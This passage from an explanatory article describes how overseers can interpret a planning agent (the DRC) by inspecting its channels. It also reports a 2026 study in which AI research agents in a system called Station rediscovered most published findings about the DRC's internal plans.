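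The last step takes the most work. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and still couldn't interpret 21 of them. But they learned things that the other tests couldn't easily have revealed, such as why the agent prefers short routes and when it would take a longer one. An explanation based on weights can also apply to boards that nobody has tested. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose explanations hold only for the prompts it examined.

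After these four steps, the DRC's overseer has a readable map of planned moves and a partial account of how the network makes it. MuZero's overseer could save a list of planned moves from the start. But she still has to test the learned parts of her system, and if MuZero's network has learned to look ahead, she also has to work through most of the second list.

### Can AI agents do the analysis?

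Much of this work is slow because people have to think of the right probe, build the test levels and interpret the results. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work instead. Chung was one of the researchers who first used probes to find the DRC's plans.

Du and Chung's system, Station, is a simulated research community. It had six agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which ran experiments, wrote papers and read one another's work. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained DRC and asked whether it formed internal plans and how these guided its behaviour. The agents had no internet access or human help.

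Du and Chung divided the original study's findings into 11 parts. Station rediscovered 75.8 per cent of them on average over three runs.

| Type of finding | Share that Station rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Probes can read future moves | 99.1% |
| How the agent forms and revises plans | 63.9% |
| Changing the plan changes the behaviour | 60.5% |

Runs averaged about 44 hours of experiments, and the agents wrote 7.5 to 9 million tokens. After a third of the run, 72.4 per cent of the findings were in place. Two other AI research systems, given at least as much time for experiments, found between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent. They often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, and then had little to build on.

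The scores for the three types of finding aren't equally informative. Two of the four findings on probing only required the agents to probe the right layers and use a probe that looks at a small area. One of the three on interventions required levels with a short and a long route, as in the original study, so agents that used a different but equally good test would have lost credit. Still, the agents did struggle to get from a successful probe to an explanation, and they failed to discover that the DRC extends its plans from both boxes and targets.

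The agents also weren't good at deciding what was worth studying. One of the original researchers rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the published findings, and gave three quarters a 1 or 2 out of 5. The agents did better when a supervising agent made them stay with a research direction and the system regularly prompted them to review their own work. Without these two measures, they rediscovered 57.9 per cent of the findings.

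The original study may have been in some of the models' training data, since it appeared in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs ranged from January 2025 to January 2026. But memorization alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the other systems used the same models and did far worse, and a finding counted only if the agents supported it with experiments.

AI agents can therefore already do much of the probing and some of the causal testing on a small network, which makes it more practical to run these checks on many saved copies of a system during training. But Du and Chung asked the agents to look for plans in a network where people had already found them. An overseer checking a new system wouldn't know whether it contained a plan or what form it would take, and the agents were weakest at that kind of judgement.
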